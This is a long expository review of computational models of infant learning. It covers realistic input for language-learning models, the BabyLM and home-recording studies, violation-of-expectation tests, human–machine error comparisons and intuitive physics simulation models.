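Picking out the language in the input is hard because what counts as language varies. Tongue clicks are consonants in some languages but just noises in English. Hand movements accompany speech in a hearing family but are the language itself in a family that signs. Even a learner who knew that only voices mattered would have to separate them from the sounds of the television and the washing machine. Adults do this partly by recognising words, which an infant can't yet do. The infant also shouldn't ignore everything that isn't speech,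 since seeing a ball may help her learn the word. Dupoux therefore wants the model itself to select the relevant input.

Cleaning the data can make learning look easier or harder than it is. Programs that find words in a perfect transcript of consonants and vowels fail badly on recorded speech. But a transcript also omits the melody and pauses of speech, which may help a child find where a phrase ends, so using one can make grammar seem harder to learn.

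Mark Gold proved in 1967 that the order of the sentences also matters. In his set-up, a learner receives grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Imagine languages whose only word is *ha*. In language 1, the only sentence is "ha". Language 2 also has "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. One more language allows sentences of any length.

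Suppose that a malicious speaker repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1. The learner must do so eventually, or it would fail whenever language 1 was the right answer. The speaker then adds "ha ha" until the learner guesses language 2, then adds "ha ha ha", and so on. Every string eventually appears, so the speaker is using the unlimited language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. Even though these languages are very simple, no learner can succeed on all of them.

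The trap works because the speaker can choose each sentence to suit the learner's last guess. Gold showed that if a fixed program of a suitably restricted kind produces the sentences, a learner can master even the most complex grammars. The learner lists all such programs and always guesses the first one that matches every sentence so far. Each wrong program eventually fails to match, so the learner reaches a correct one and stays with it. Gold set no time limit, so this might take a million years.

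The theorem doesn't settle how children learn, because parents don't choose their sentences to mislead children or by following a simple program. But it does show that a wrong assumption about how parents choose their sentences may lead a modeller to mistake an easy learning problem for an impossible one, or the reverse.

### The case for simplifying

Dupoux knows that this demand runs against normal scientific practice. Researchers usually make progress by breaking a complicated problem into simple ones, and much of what they know about infant learning comes from artificial languages with only a few words. Such results sometimes hold up at a larger scale. Listeners can pick out the words of a tiny artificial language from an unbroken stream of syllables, using only the statistics of the stream. Frank, Tenenbaum and Gibson (2013), in *Learning and Long-Term Retention of Large-Scale Artificial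 Languages*, found that adults could also learn words from much larger languages of this kind, and remembered them for years.

Simple materials also help to establish causes. *From data to discovery* notes that recordings of everyday life are realistic but a poor guide to cause and effect, because nobody has varied one thing at a time. A mother who talks a lot may also read a lot to her child, and a recording can't separate the effects of talking and reading.

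Dupoux answers that learning is a special case because its outcome is so sensitive to the details of the input. A small mistake about the input produces a different learning problem. Researchers also can't start with clean data and add the complications later, because no one has a complete list of them. He accepts, though, that there is no point in reproducing sounds that infants can't hear or details too fine for them to see.

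How much realism a study needs depends on its claim. A search for candidate procedures can reasonably begin with a toy language, as the successes with adults suggest. But a sufficiency claim about infants covers both the design and the input, so anyone who simplifies the input has to show that the simplification makes no difference. The clustering programs failed that test. A working model also lets a researcher combine realism with control by training it twice on the same recordings, with one feature changed the second time.

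### How much a child hears

A realistic system should also learn from about as much input as a child gets. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2016, trained on more than 10,000 hours of transcribed speech, plus a few billion words of text. Dupoux estimates that people address between 700 and 4,000 hours of speech to a child by the age of four, or 8 to 44 million words. The low figures come from a Mayan community where adults talk to young children much less than adults in American cities do. A four-year-old there understands speech after about a fourteenth of the hours that Deep Speech 2 trained on, and without transcripts.

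These estimates are rough because some of the underlying studies counted words and others utterances, which Dupoux had to convert into hours. They also leave out overheard speech, which would about double the Mayan total. Even so, the amount of speech differs between families by a factor of ten or more, while the ages at which children babble and say their first words differ far less. All the infants in his comparison began to babble in syllables between six and ten months. A good model should therefore be able to learn from much less speech than a child hears in the most talkative home.

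### Recording from the child's position

To give a program the input a child gets, researchers first have to record it. For decades, they relied on visits of about an hour. In *Reverse Engineering Language Acquisition with Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings*, Lavechin, de Seyssel and colleagues describe an alternative in which the child wears a small recorder in a breast pocket for eight hours or more. The family can forget about it, and the recording includes meals, car journeys and silence. When Elika Bergelson and colleagues made both hour-long videos and day-long audio recordings of the same families, they found more speech per hour in the videos. People seem to talk more when they know they are being filmed for an hour, so short visits probably lead researchers to overestimate how much speech children hear.

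Audio can't show what the child was looking at. For the SAYCam collection, three families put a small camera on their child's head for about two hours a week, from roughly six months to two and a half years of age. BabyView is newer and larger, and its better cameras also record head movement. Researchers have used such footage to train networks on vision as well as language, including video models that they then tested on naive physics.

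The best-known result on language comes from Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. The network received still frames together with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. Training gave a frame and an utterance similar vectors if they had occurred together, and dissimilar ones if they had not. In the main test, the network had to match a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures. It chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did less well with photographs of objects that had not appeared in its training video.

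The result supports the limited claim that a small slice of one child's experience contains enough information to link some common words to the things they name, without any built-in knowledge of words or objects. But the network learned from transcripts that already divided speech into words, while a child has to find the words in the sound. *A computational model of early language acquisition from audiovisual experiences* (2019) had used the actual sound of speech in infants' homes but simplified the visual input. Its model received labels for the objects in view instead of pictures, and it was trained only on utterances that contained a concrete noun.

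### Training on child-sized data

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has challenged researchers to train language models on no more words than a child might hear. Its two main divisions limit the training text to 10 million and 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the 2026 edition adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

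The main test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether the model rates the grammatical one as more probable. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entries scored 81 per cent with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million. An individual adult scores about 90 per cent, and a majority vote of adults scores 96.

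That is close, but the gap is much wider on the constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake children hardly ever hear corrected. Models trained on child-sized amounts of data performed barely above chance on questions like this, and raising the amount from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't refute the argument that children need some innate grammar, but don't confirm it either, since a different design might succeed.

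The training also may not have been very childlike. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first edition was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. In the second edition entrants could choose their own text, and the winners took two thirds of theirs from educational web pages and machine-written material. Speech to children made up about a tenth. Most entrants also train on the data several times, and a network that makes ten passes through 100 million words has received a billion. The organisers argued that people can also revisit their experience, through memory, but Bazin and colleagues object that this is an assumption about how children learn grammar, for which the organisers gave no evidence.

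Networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on the main grammar test as networks trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents roughly do, didn't reliably help either. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learn differently from children. Their argument is strongest for the contrast between speech and writing, because infants don't learn to talk from written text. It is weaker for speech addressed to children, since developmental researchers disagree about how much that matters to children.

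All these models start from written words. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews models that start from sound. One of them, STELA, learns by predicting which continuation of the speech so far is the true one and which are taken from elsewhere in the recording. It then sorts its own representations into a limited set of units, and a second network learns to predict the next unit. STELA was trained on English or French audiobooks, in amounts from 50 hours to 3,200, the most that a child might hear by the age of three. It distinguished the sounds of its training language 75 per cent of the time after 50 hours and 81 per cent after 3,200. It rated real words as more probable than invented ones, such as "camp" over "pamp", in only 63 per cent of pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. So prediction alone can teach a learner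 something about the sounds of a language and less about its words, at least when the speech comes from professional readers. Unlike infants, STELA also kept improving on the sounds of the foreign language, although its test covered every foreign contrast and infant studies have mostly used a few selected ones.

### A model for each child

In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a complete record. They installed cameras and microphones in fifteen homes, recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a child's first 1,000 days, and trained a separate model for each of eight children. Each model received the speech around one child day by day, in the original order. It learned to divide the sound into 20-millisecond units, predict the next unit, and store sequences it could predict reliably. The researchers compared each model's vocabulary with monthly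 reports from the child's caregivers. On average, the models reached each vocabulary milestone within 22 days of the child.

Frijda's worry applies here. Even after five passes through the recordings, the model had learned hardly any words. The researchers therefore made it go back over earlier speech at the end of each simulated day, for a total of 25 to 40 exposures. They justify this by noting that the brain replays recent experience during sleep. That is independent evidence for replay, but not for the amount, which they chose for each child so that the model's growth curve would match the child's. They also used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its weights, and the age at which she knew half the words on the list to set when its word learning sped up. The close match in timing is therefore partly a result of the fitting. The stronger evidence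 is that one design worked in all eight homes, and that the models acquired nouns in much the same order as the children.

The home recordings were too noisy to give to the models directly, so software transcribed the speech and a synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, one modelled on the mother's. This removed the noise, the echoes and the speakers' own intonation. Programs already trained on English made the selection that Dupoux wanted the learner to make.

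A model must also learn from as little speech as some children hear. When Raviv and colleagues gave one model only 30 per cent of the child's daily speech, about 2.6 hours, it learned 80 of the 649 words on the list by the age of two. With 10 per cent it learned none. By Dupoux's estimates, a Mayan child hears about 1.4 hours of speech a day, including what she overhears. If children in such communities start to talk at nearly the usual age, a model that needs several hours a day lacks something they have.

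### What a fixed recording leaves out

One candidate is the child's own part in the exchange. A recording stays the same whatever the program does, but when a child babbles, points or drops her spoon, she affects what adults say next. Dupoux describes the child and the people around her as two coupled systems that change each other.

In his own proposal, he leaves this out and treats the input as fixed. He defends the choice as a worst case, because if a program can learn from speech that doesn't adapt to its progress, attentive parents should only make the task easier. He adds that adults in some cultures rarely address infants directly, so much early learning must be possible with little feedback.

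That defence works for speech the child overhears, but less well for replies to the child. If a toddler says "ba" and her father answers "Yes, ball!", his answer is informative because it follows her attempt. A program trained on the recording receives the answer but made no attempt of its own, so it can't learn from the connection between the two.

Ian Howard and Piers Messum studied such exchanges in *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages* (2014), using Elija, a computational model of an infant with a simulated voice. Elija first explored movements of its vocal tract and discovered some that made sounds. Native speakers of English, French and German then played the caregiver and responded to the sounds if it felt natural to do so. A fixed recording couldn't have supplied these responses, because nobody had heard Elija's sounds before. Most theories assume that a child learns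 to pronounce by comparing her own sounds with those she hears. Howard and Messum were testing an alternative in which she doesn't have to imitate, because she learns from caregivers' responses what her sounds count as in their language.

Training through live conversation is hard to scale, because real adults can't spend 3,000 hours talking to a program. Researchers could simulate the adults too, but then they would need a caregiver model as realistic as the child model, and would have to test each separately. Interaction also matters outside language. An infant learns what holds a tower up partly by knocking it down, whereas a network trained on her head-camera footage receives images of the fall but has no control over the push that caused it.

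## Testing people and machines on the same abilities

Once the model runs, the researcher has to compare it with the target. Earlier researchers on language learning had proposed up to nine criteria for a successful model, including the plausibility of its mechanism. Dupoux replaces them with one, which he calls *cognitive indistinguishability*. A human and a machine are cognitively indistinguishable on a set of tests if their scores overlap. Suppose two-year-olds score between 70 and 85 per cent on a test of word recognition. A model that scores 78 per cent is indistinguishable from them on that test, but one that scores 99 per cent is not, because it does better than they do.

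The criterion is only as demanding as the tests. A pocket calculator and a ten-year-old may get the same marks on ten easy sums, but timing them would reveal a difference. Dupoux wants his tests to measure what a learner knows about their language at each age, which is a question at Marr's computational level. Passing them therefore can't show that a system uses the same processes as a child.

### What makes a test usable

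Dupoux asks that a test be valid, reliable and administrable. A *valid* test measures only the ability in question. For example, a test of word order can pair "the boy kicked a ball" with "the kicked boy a ball". Only the order differs, so a learner who prefers the first must be responding to the order. A *reliable* test gives about the same result when repeated. Researchers can check this by comparing people with each other or testing them twice, and by retraining the model from different starting weights. Judgements of grammar are reliable by this standard, as online experiments reproduced 97 per cent of the textbook results.

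An *administrable* test is one that researchers can give to adults, infants and machines alike. Adults can follow instructions, but with infants the experimenter has to rely on things they do anyway, such as looking and listening. A program that predicts speech has no way to answer "same" or "different", so the researcher must write a *task interface*, which turns the program's internal state into an answer. The interface can compare the vectors of two words to test whether they sound alike, or use the probability that the model assigns to a sentence to test whether it is acceptable. The interface must not contain knowledge of the right answers, because the researcher might then credit the model with knowledge she had supplied.

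These requirements explain why Dupoux rejects the best-known test of a machine's mind, Alan Turing's imitation game. Turing proposed it in 1950 to decide whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Dupoux doubts the game's validity because "thinking" is an everyday notion, not a well-defined ability, so it is unclear what the game measures. Judges are also easy to fool, so success may depend more on the judge than on the machine. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA fooled people with simple rules for manipulating text.

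### Looking longer at the impossible

The usual test of naive physics in infants is *violation of expectation*, which compares their reactions to a possible and an impossible event. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the 1985 experiment that introduced it. Infants of five and a half months first watched a screen rotate backwards through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest and looked for less time, which psychologists call *habituation*. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it rotated the full 180 degrees, through the space the box should have occupied. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen that movement many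 times.

The researchers concluded that the infants remembered the hidden box and expected it to stop the screen. To rule out the simpler explanation that infants just like watching a screen turn all the way over, they also ran the test with the box outside the screen's path. Infants then no longer looked longer at the full rotation.

In a later experiment with a better control, a toy rabbit moved behind a screen with a window in its upper half. Infants looked longer when a rabbit tall enough to show in the window did not appear there than when the rabbit was too short to show. The difference disappeared if the experimenters had first shown them two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen. The test events were the same as before, so their appearance alone could not explain the longer looks. According to Margoni and colleagues, seeing two rabbits let the infants explain the event as one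 rabbit going in on the left and another coming out on the right.

A model doesn't look at anything for longer, so researchers use a *surprise score* instead. If the model assigns probabilities to events, the score can be

surprise = −log₂ P(event)

Suppose a model has registered the box and gives a probability of 0.8 to the screen stopping and 0.01 to a full rotation. The first event scores about 0.3 and the second about 6.6. If the model is a network that predicts video, the score can be its prediction error. The model passes if it scores the impossible event higher than the possible one. Several tests of naive physics in video models work this way.

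"Surprise" here means prediction error, which is not an emotion or even a close counterpart of an infant's look. A video of leaves in the wind may produce more prediction error than one in which a ball vanishes, so the possible and impossible events being compared have to match in everything but the violation. The researcher must also decide how to combine the errors over time, and that choice may determine whether she concludes that the network "noticed" the violation. If a network's error is 1 on 97 frames and jumps to 10 on the three frames in which the ball vanishes, the average rises only from 1 to 1.27, while the highest error rises tenfold.

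### The dispute over what a longer look means

In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) argues that it should not. He contrasts the method with simpler tests, such as whether newborns look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's. If they do, they can tell the two apart. To conclude from longer looks that infants know an event is impossible, researchers must also assume that the infants attended to the relevant features, interpreted them as adults do, and looked longer because of the violation. Experimenters can't control for all of an event's many features. Infants also sometimes look longer at familiar things, perhaps because they haven't finished taking them in, and the full rotation of the screen was familiar. The condition with the box out of the way addresses this last objection well, since a preference for the familiar movement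 should have appeared there too. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) replied to Paulus with evidence that the method measures what its users think it does.

The best evidence on whether looking reflects more than visual novelty comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, about both objects and agents, and calculated two differences within each study:

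- The effect of a violation is the time infants looked at the unexpected event minus the time they looked at the expected one.
- The effect of visual novelty is the time they looked at the expected event, which also looked new, minus the time they looked at the last habituation event.

Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer because of a violation and 1.7 seconds longer because of novelty. Different factors influenced the two effects, which suggests that the violation effect was not just a response to novelty. Infants who had habituated more strongly responded more to novelty but not to violations, and older infants responded less to violations but not to novelty.

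This makes it hard to explain all the findings as a preference for new sights, though it doesn't show that every study is sound. The effect of violations is modest, at 0.29 standard deviations. If looking times followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen look at an unexpected event would be longer than one at an expected event only about 58 per cent of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because one of two statistical checks suggested that studies with weak results were missing from the published record.

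Other measures haven't settled the question. *Infant cognition* (2009) recommended measuring infants' pupils, which widen with arousal, and varying novelty and plausibility separately, so that an event could be familiar but impossible, or new but possible. But *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports that the pupils of nine- to ten-month-olds did not respond consistently to violations across different kinds of knowledge. The setting may also matter, since *Amazed or Amused* (2026) cites earlier findings that infants smile and laugh when people do something odd but possible.

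Because of this dispute, a modeller who compares a network with infants should calculate both of Kunin and colleagues' differences for the network too. A network whose error rises only when the picture looks new might reproduce the infants' longer looks in some experiments without having any expectation about solid objects.

### Ceilings, floors and fair conditions

How consistently people answer a question limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Suppose 70 per cent of people shown a picture of a pile of plates say it will fall, and the rest say it won't. A model that has to predict each person's answer from the picture can be right at most 70 per cent of the time, by always giving the majority answer. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. A score of 66 per cent is excellent if the ceiling is 70 per cent, but poor if it is 95.

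The test also needs a baseline, and chance is often too low. A researcher can give the same test to the same network before training, when its weights are still random. If the impossible videos are brighter than the possible ones, even an untrained network may make larger errors on them. If it picks out the impossible event in 65 per cent of pairs because of a flaw like this, a trained network that scores 70 per cent has gained only five points from training.

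People and machines may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. A tired speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but their hands may just be clumsy, so psychologists measure their looking instead. Firestone wants researchers to make the same allowances for machines, and gives three ways to do it.

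Researchers can impose human limits on the machine. An *adversarial image* is a picture designed to make a machine misclassify it, often by changing a photograph so slightly that people see no difference. A network may then label a daisy as a jaguar. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person's eye blurs such details. This difference could explain some of these errors, which many researchers took as proof that networks and people process pictures very differently. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and altered a photograph of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. The changes now had to survive the blurring, and they gave the cat doglike features. People who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

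Researchers can impose the machine's limits on people. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of stripes and noise as a "crossword puzzle". A person would never say that, but people are free to say "black and white stripes", while the network can only output labels from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list that included the network's label, they chose that label more often than chance would predict. Researchers can also show people a picture only briefly, which gives them less chance to reconsider, because many networks process a picture in a single pass.

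Researchers comparing people and machines can adapt the task to each. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets slightly smaller. On the same patches, the accuracy of networks declined gradually, which suggested that only people depend on a few crucial features. However, the experimenters had selected those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected by testing a network, that network's accuracy also dropped sharply.

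Some differences remain even when people and machines are tested on equal terms. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. The networks and people chose from the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out poor eyesight as a cause. Firestone therefore considers this a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that type.

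One risk of his approach is that a researcher who can keep adjusting the conditions may stop only when the machine passes. An adjustment is more convincing if it corresponds to a measured limit, such as the sharpness of human vision. The opposite mistake is to judge a machine against an idealised human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and points out that critics scrutinise the scores of artificial systems much more than those of the people they compare them with. Firestone gives the example of Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match primate brains and behaviour, which would probably give a small child a low behavioural score.

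### Making the same mistakes

People and image-classifying networks both classify about 96 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, which leaves few errors to compare. Two systems can also be equally accurate for different reasons. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore tested whether people and networks failed on the same unfamiliar pictures: line drawings, black silhouettes, and objects with the surface of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin.

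Some overlap will happen by chance. If two observers are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability

chance agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If each is 90 per cent correct, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. So the fact that they agree on 82 pictures out of 100 shows nothing except that both are good at the task. *Error consistency*, measured by a statistic called Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

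κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose they agree on 90 pictures. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Each observer got ten pictures wrong, and they shared five of those errors, whereas chance would have given them only one in common. With the same 90 per cent accuracy, kappa would have been 1 if they had shared all ten errors and −0.11 if they had shared none.

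Geirhos and colleagues found that people agreed with each other fairly well on the pictures with conflicting shape and surface, with an average kappa of 0.33. This is the realistic target for a model, since even two people don't reach 1, which would be perfect agreement. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, reached only 0.07 with people. So did CORnet-S, whose builders had modelled it on the primate visual system and which led the Brain-Score ranking. The two networks agreed with each other at 0.71, so by this measure CORnet-S behaved much more like ResNet-50 than like a person.

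These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Two observers who differ in accuracy can't share all their errors. On average, people identified 75 per cent of the silhouettes and the networks 54 per cent. Even if such a network failed on every silhouette that a person failed on, it would also fail on another 21 per cent, so kappa could be no higher than 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that gaps in accuracy partly explain the low agreement between people and networks, and that biased choices may explain the high agreement among networks. Two networks that both answer "elephant" whenever the evidence is weak will make many of the same mistakes, even if they represent the pictures differently. In that paper's comparison with recordings from monkeys' brains, the networks agreed with each other (0.23) about as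 much as the monkeys did (0.22), but agreed less with the monkeys (0.13).

Errors are informative because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Two students who both write "Paris" as the capital of France may have studied separately, but if both write "Marseille", a teacher will suspect a common source. Two systems that use the same procedure must share a pattern of errors, but as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, systems that share a pattern of errors could still use different procedures.

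A model's mistakes can also lead to new predictions about people. Programs that look for words in running speech tend to join words that often occur together, so that "read it" becomes "readit", and to split others, so that "butterfly" becomes "butter" and "fly". Dupoux suggests that infants may face the same difficulties. Ngon, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *(Non)words, (non)words, (non)words*, tested this with eleven-month-olds learning French. They used a very simple program to count how often short sequences of sound occur in transcripts of speech to children. It picked out some frequent two-syllable sequences that are not words, for instance because they straddle two words. In two experiments, the infants listened longer to such sequences than to rare ones. In a third, they showed no preference between the frequent non-words and equally common real words.

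Researchers who started from a list of French words would not have predicted the first result, because it concerns things that infants should not have learned. The third experiment is weaker evidence, because infants might tell words from non-words but find both equally interesting. The results also don't support this program over others, since any learner that stores frequent sequences would make similar mistakes. Larsen, Cristia and Dupoux took a step towards choosing between programs by comparing how well each program's output predicted the words that parents reported their children knew.

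### Prediction against experiment

Ngon and colleagues derived a prediction from a model and designed an experiment to test it. Much vision research instead ranks networks by how well they predict large collections of human responses or brain recordings. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that this is the wrong way to choose a model, and that good theories should explain experiments in which researchers vary one factor to test a hypothesis.

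Many features of the world occur together. In ordinary photographs, for example, things shaped like a cat also have a cat's fur. A network that classifies by fur will therefore predict the answers of people who classify by shape. More photographs of the same kind won't reveal the difference, but a picture of a cat with elephant skin will. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar case, in which people and a network learned to classify objects made of several parts. The network seemed to do as well as people. But when the experimenters swapped the upper and lower parts, people changed their classification and the network did not. The parts alone had been enough to get the right answers in training, so the network had never needed to use the relation between them. The same post quotes a complaint that peer review encourages researchers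 to look for similarities between networks and people and to play down the differences.

The journal published many replies with the article. Some defenders of benchmarks objected that the critics had no better model to offer. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that a network which can handle almost any picture lets psychologists study the way many abilities fit together, as well as single effects. That is an advantage over a small model built to explain one experiment, and it is close to Dupoux's reason for insisting on scale. Slagter (2023) sided more with the critics, and added that people direct their perception, whereas most networks passively receive pictures. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, another reply, reports that the mismatch between the strategies of networks and people grows as networks become larger and more accurate. If so,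 rising accuracy does not show that a network is becoming a better model of human vision.

Different training can remove some of these mismatches. Geirhos and other colleagues repainted a set of training pictures in random styles, so that texture no longer revealed what the object was. Networks trained on these pictures classified the cat with elephant skin as a cat. This showed that the difference found in the controlled experiment came from the training data rather than a fixed limit of the networks' design.

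A benchmark can consist of controlled experiments, such as a collection of matched possible and impossible events. Researchers then have to report the score for each manipulation separately, because an average can hide a failure. A network that scores 95 per cent on nine manipulations and 50 per cent on the tenth, by guessing between two options, still averages 90.5 per cent. The tenth may be the only one that tests whether the network expects a hidden box to stop a screen.

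## Naive physics as simulation with built-in knowledge

An infant who looks longer when a screen swings through a hidden box seems to expect both *permanence*, meaning that things don't appear or vanish for no reason, and *solidity*, meaning that two things can't occupy the same space at once. Psychologists have also tested whether infants expect *continuity*, meaning that an object moves along a connected path, and *support*, meaning that it falls if nothing holds it up. In a typical test of continuity, a toy goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

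These expectations appear early. By three months, infants show some awareness that an unsupported object should fall, according to *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*. In 1992, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues reported signs that infants of about two and a half months expect objects to be solid. Signs of object permanence appear by three and a half months. By about six months, infants expect different things of rigid objects, soft objects and liquids, according to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*. Infants keep refining their grasp of collisions, support and containment during the first year.

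By twelve months, infants' expectations also seem to come in degrees. Ernő Téglás and colleagues showed infants a container in which objects of different kinds bounced around, then hid the inside until one object came out through a hole. The less probable the exit, the longer the infants looked. Davis and Marcus (2015) criticize the theory this result is often used to support, but in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* they call the fit between probability and looking time "astonishingly precise".

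### Innate or learned

The *core knowledge* hypothesis, which Spelke has done most to develop, is that infants start with innate or very early systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. The main rival hypothesis is that infants learn from experience what to expect. In one version, they learn rules and extend them to things that look similar, so a child who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table would expect a half-supported plate to fall too.

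Infants' early age is weaker evidence for core knowledge than it might seem, because a three-month-old has already spent several hundred hours awake. Munakata and colleagues' network also acquired a form of object permanence gradually, without a built-in principle. The order of development is better evidence. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), infants use their expectations about how objects behave to tell where one object ends and another begins before they use colour or texture. If they were generalising from appearances, they should have used colour and texture among the first cues. However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes the question of innateness as unresolved.

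### A physics engine in the head

Wherever the knowledge comes from, people can apply it to scenes they have never encountered. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) propose that they do this with an *intuitive physics engine*, a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. A game engine stores the position, shape, mass and velocity of each object. It applies simple physical rules to work out where everything will be a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation from the new positions.

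Mental simulation differs from an exact calculation because people don't know exactly where things are. So each run starts from a slightly different guess about the scene, and the judgement depends on how the runs turn out.

Suppose a block lies near the edge of a table, with its centre of mass 1 cm inside the edge. It will stay put, because a block falls only if its centre of mass is beyond the edge. But suppose that a person's perception of its position has a standard deviation of 2 cm. In each run the engine adds a random error to the position, and the block falls if the error pushes it more than 1 cm outwards, which is half a standard deviation:

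P(fall) = P(error > 1 cm) = Φ(−1/2) ≈ 0.31

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The block falls in about 31 per cent of the runs, so the person should feel somewhat uneasy even though the block is safe. If the block lay 5 cm inside the edge, it would fall in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

The number of runs also affects the answer. With only five runs, the block has about a 16 per cent chance of never falling, in which case the person may call it safe. On another occasion it may fall twice, which gives an estimate of 40 per cent. The standard deviation of estimates from *n* runs is √(0.31 × 0.69 / *n*), or about 0.21 for five runs and 0.05 for a hundred. How much someone's answers to the same question vary is therefore a clue to how many simulations they run. From this variability, Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people run between three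 and seven.

### Towers of blocks

In their first experiment, 13 people saw each of 60 computer-generated ten-block towers six times and rated on a seven-point scale whether it would fall. The model simulated the same towers with an ordinary game engine and used the average proportion of blocks that fell as its answer. Two settings controlled the model's uncertainty about where the blocks were and about small outside forces such as a breeze or a bump. With the best settings, the model's answers correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

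Simulations without uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.64 with people's ratings. Including uncertainty made the clearest difference for a delicately balanced tower that would in fact have stood. People rated it one of the least stable in the set. The model with uncertainty gave the same result, because almost any small error in a block's position made the simulated tower fall.

One high correlation could be the result of good tuning, so the later experiments are more persuasive. The researchers kept the same uncertainty about positions and changed the question or the scene:

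- When ten people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89 per cent of the towers.
- When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, the correlation for whether a tower would fall was 0.80. It dropped to 0.63 for a version of the model that ignored mass.
- When people judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off a table after someone bumped it, the correlation was 0.89. It dropped to 0.68 if the model ignored obstacles fixed to the table.

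The researchers also tried to predict people's answers from visible features such as the height of the tower, without simulating anything. These predictions were consistently worse, and the best combination of features changed from one experiment to the next.

But the comparison rules out only the features it included. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) examined neural networks that had not learned about stability, including one trained only to reconstruct pictures of towers from different viewpoints. They trained simple decoders to predict stability from the networks' internal states. A single feature computed from the picture was the best predictor of both the decoders' judgements and people's. Some judgements about towers may therefore need no simulation.

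### A model that registers impossible events

Battaglia and colleagues gave their model the true positions of the blocks with added noise, so it never had to find the objects in a picture. It also could not handle events that broke the rules of its physics engine. In 2019, *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, by Smith, Mei and colleagues, including Spelke, presented ADEPT, a model that finds objects in pictures and can handle such events.

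ADEPT first uses a neural network to divide each video frame into objects. It then represents screens as thin slabs and everything else, from trucks to toy rabbits, as ellipsoids. The researchers chose such coarse shapes partly because young infants can keep track of an object without noticing that its shape has changed. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017) point out that game engines use similar shortcuts. The engines replace complicated shapes with simple ones, and stop calculating the motion of objects at rest until something hits them.

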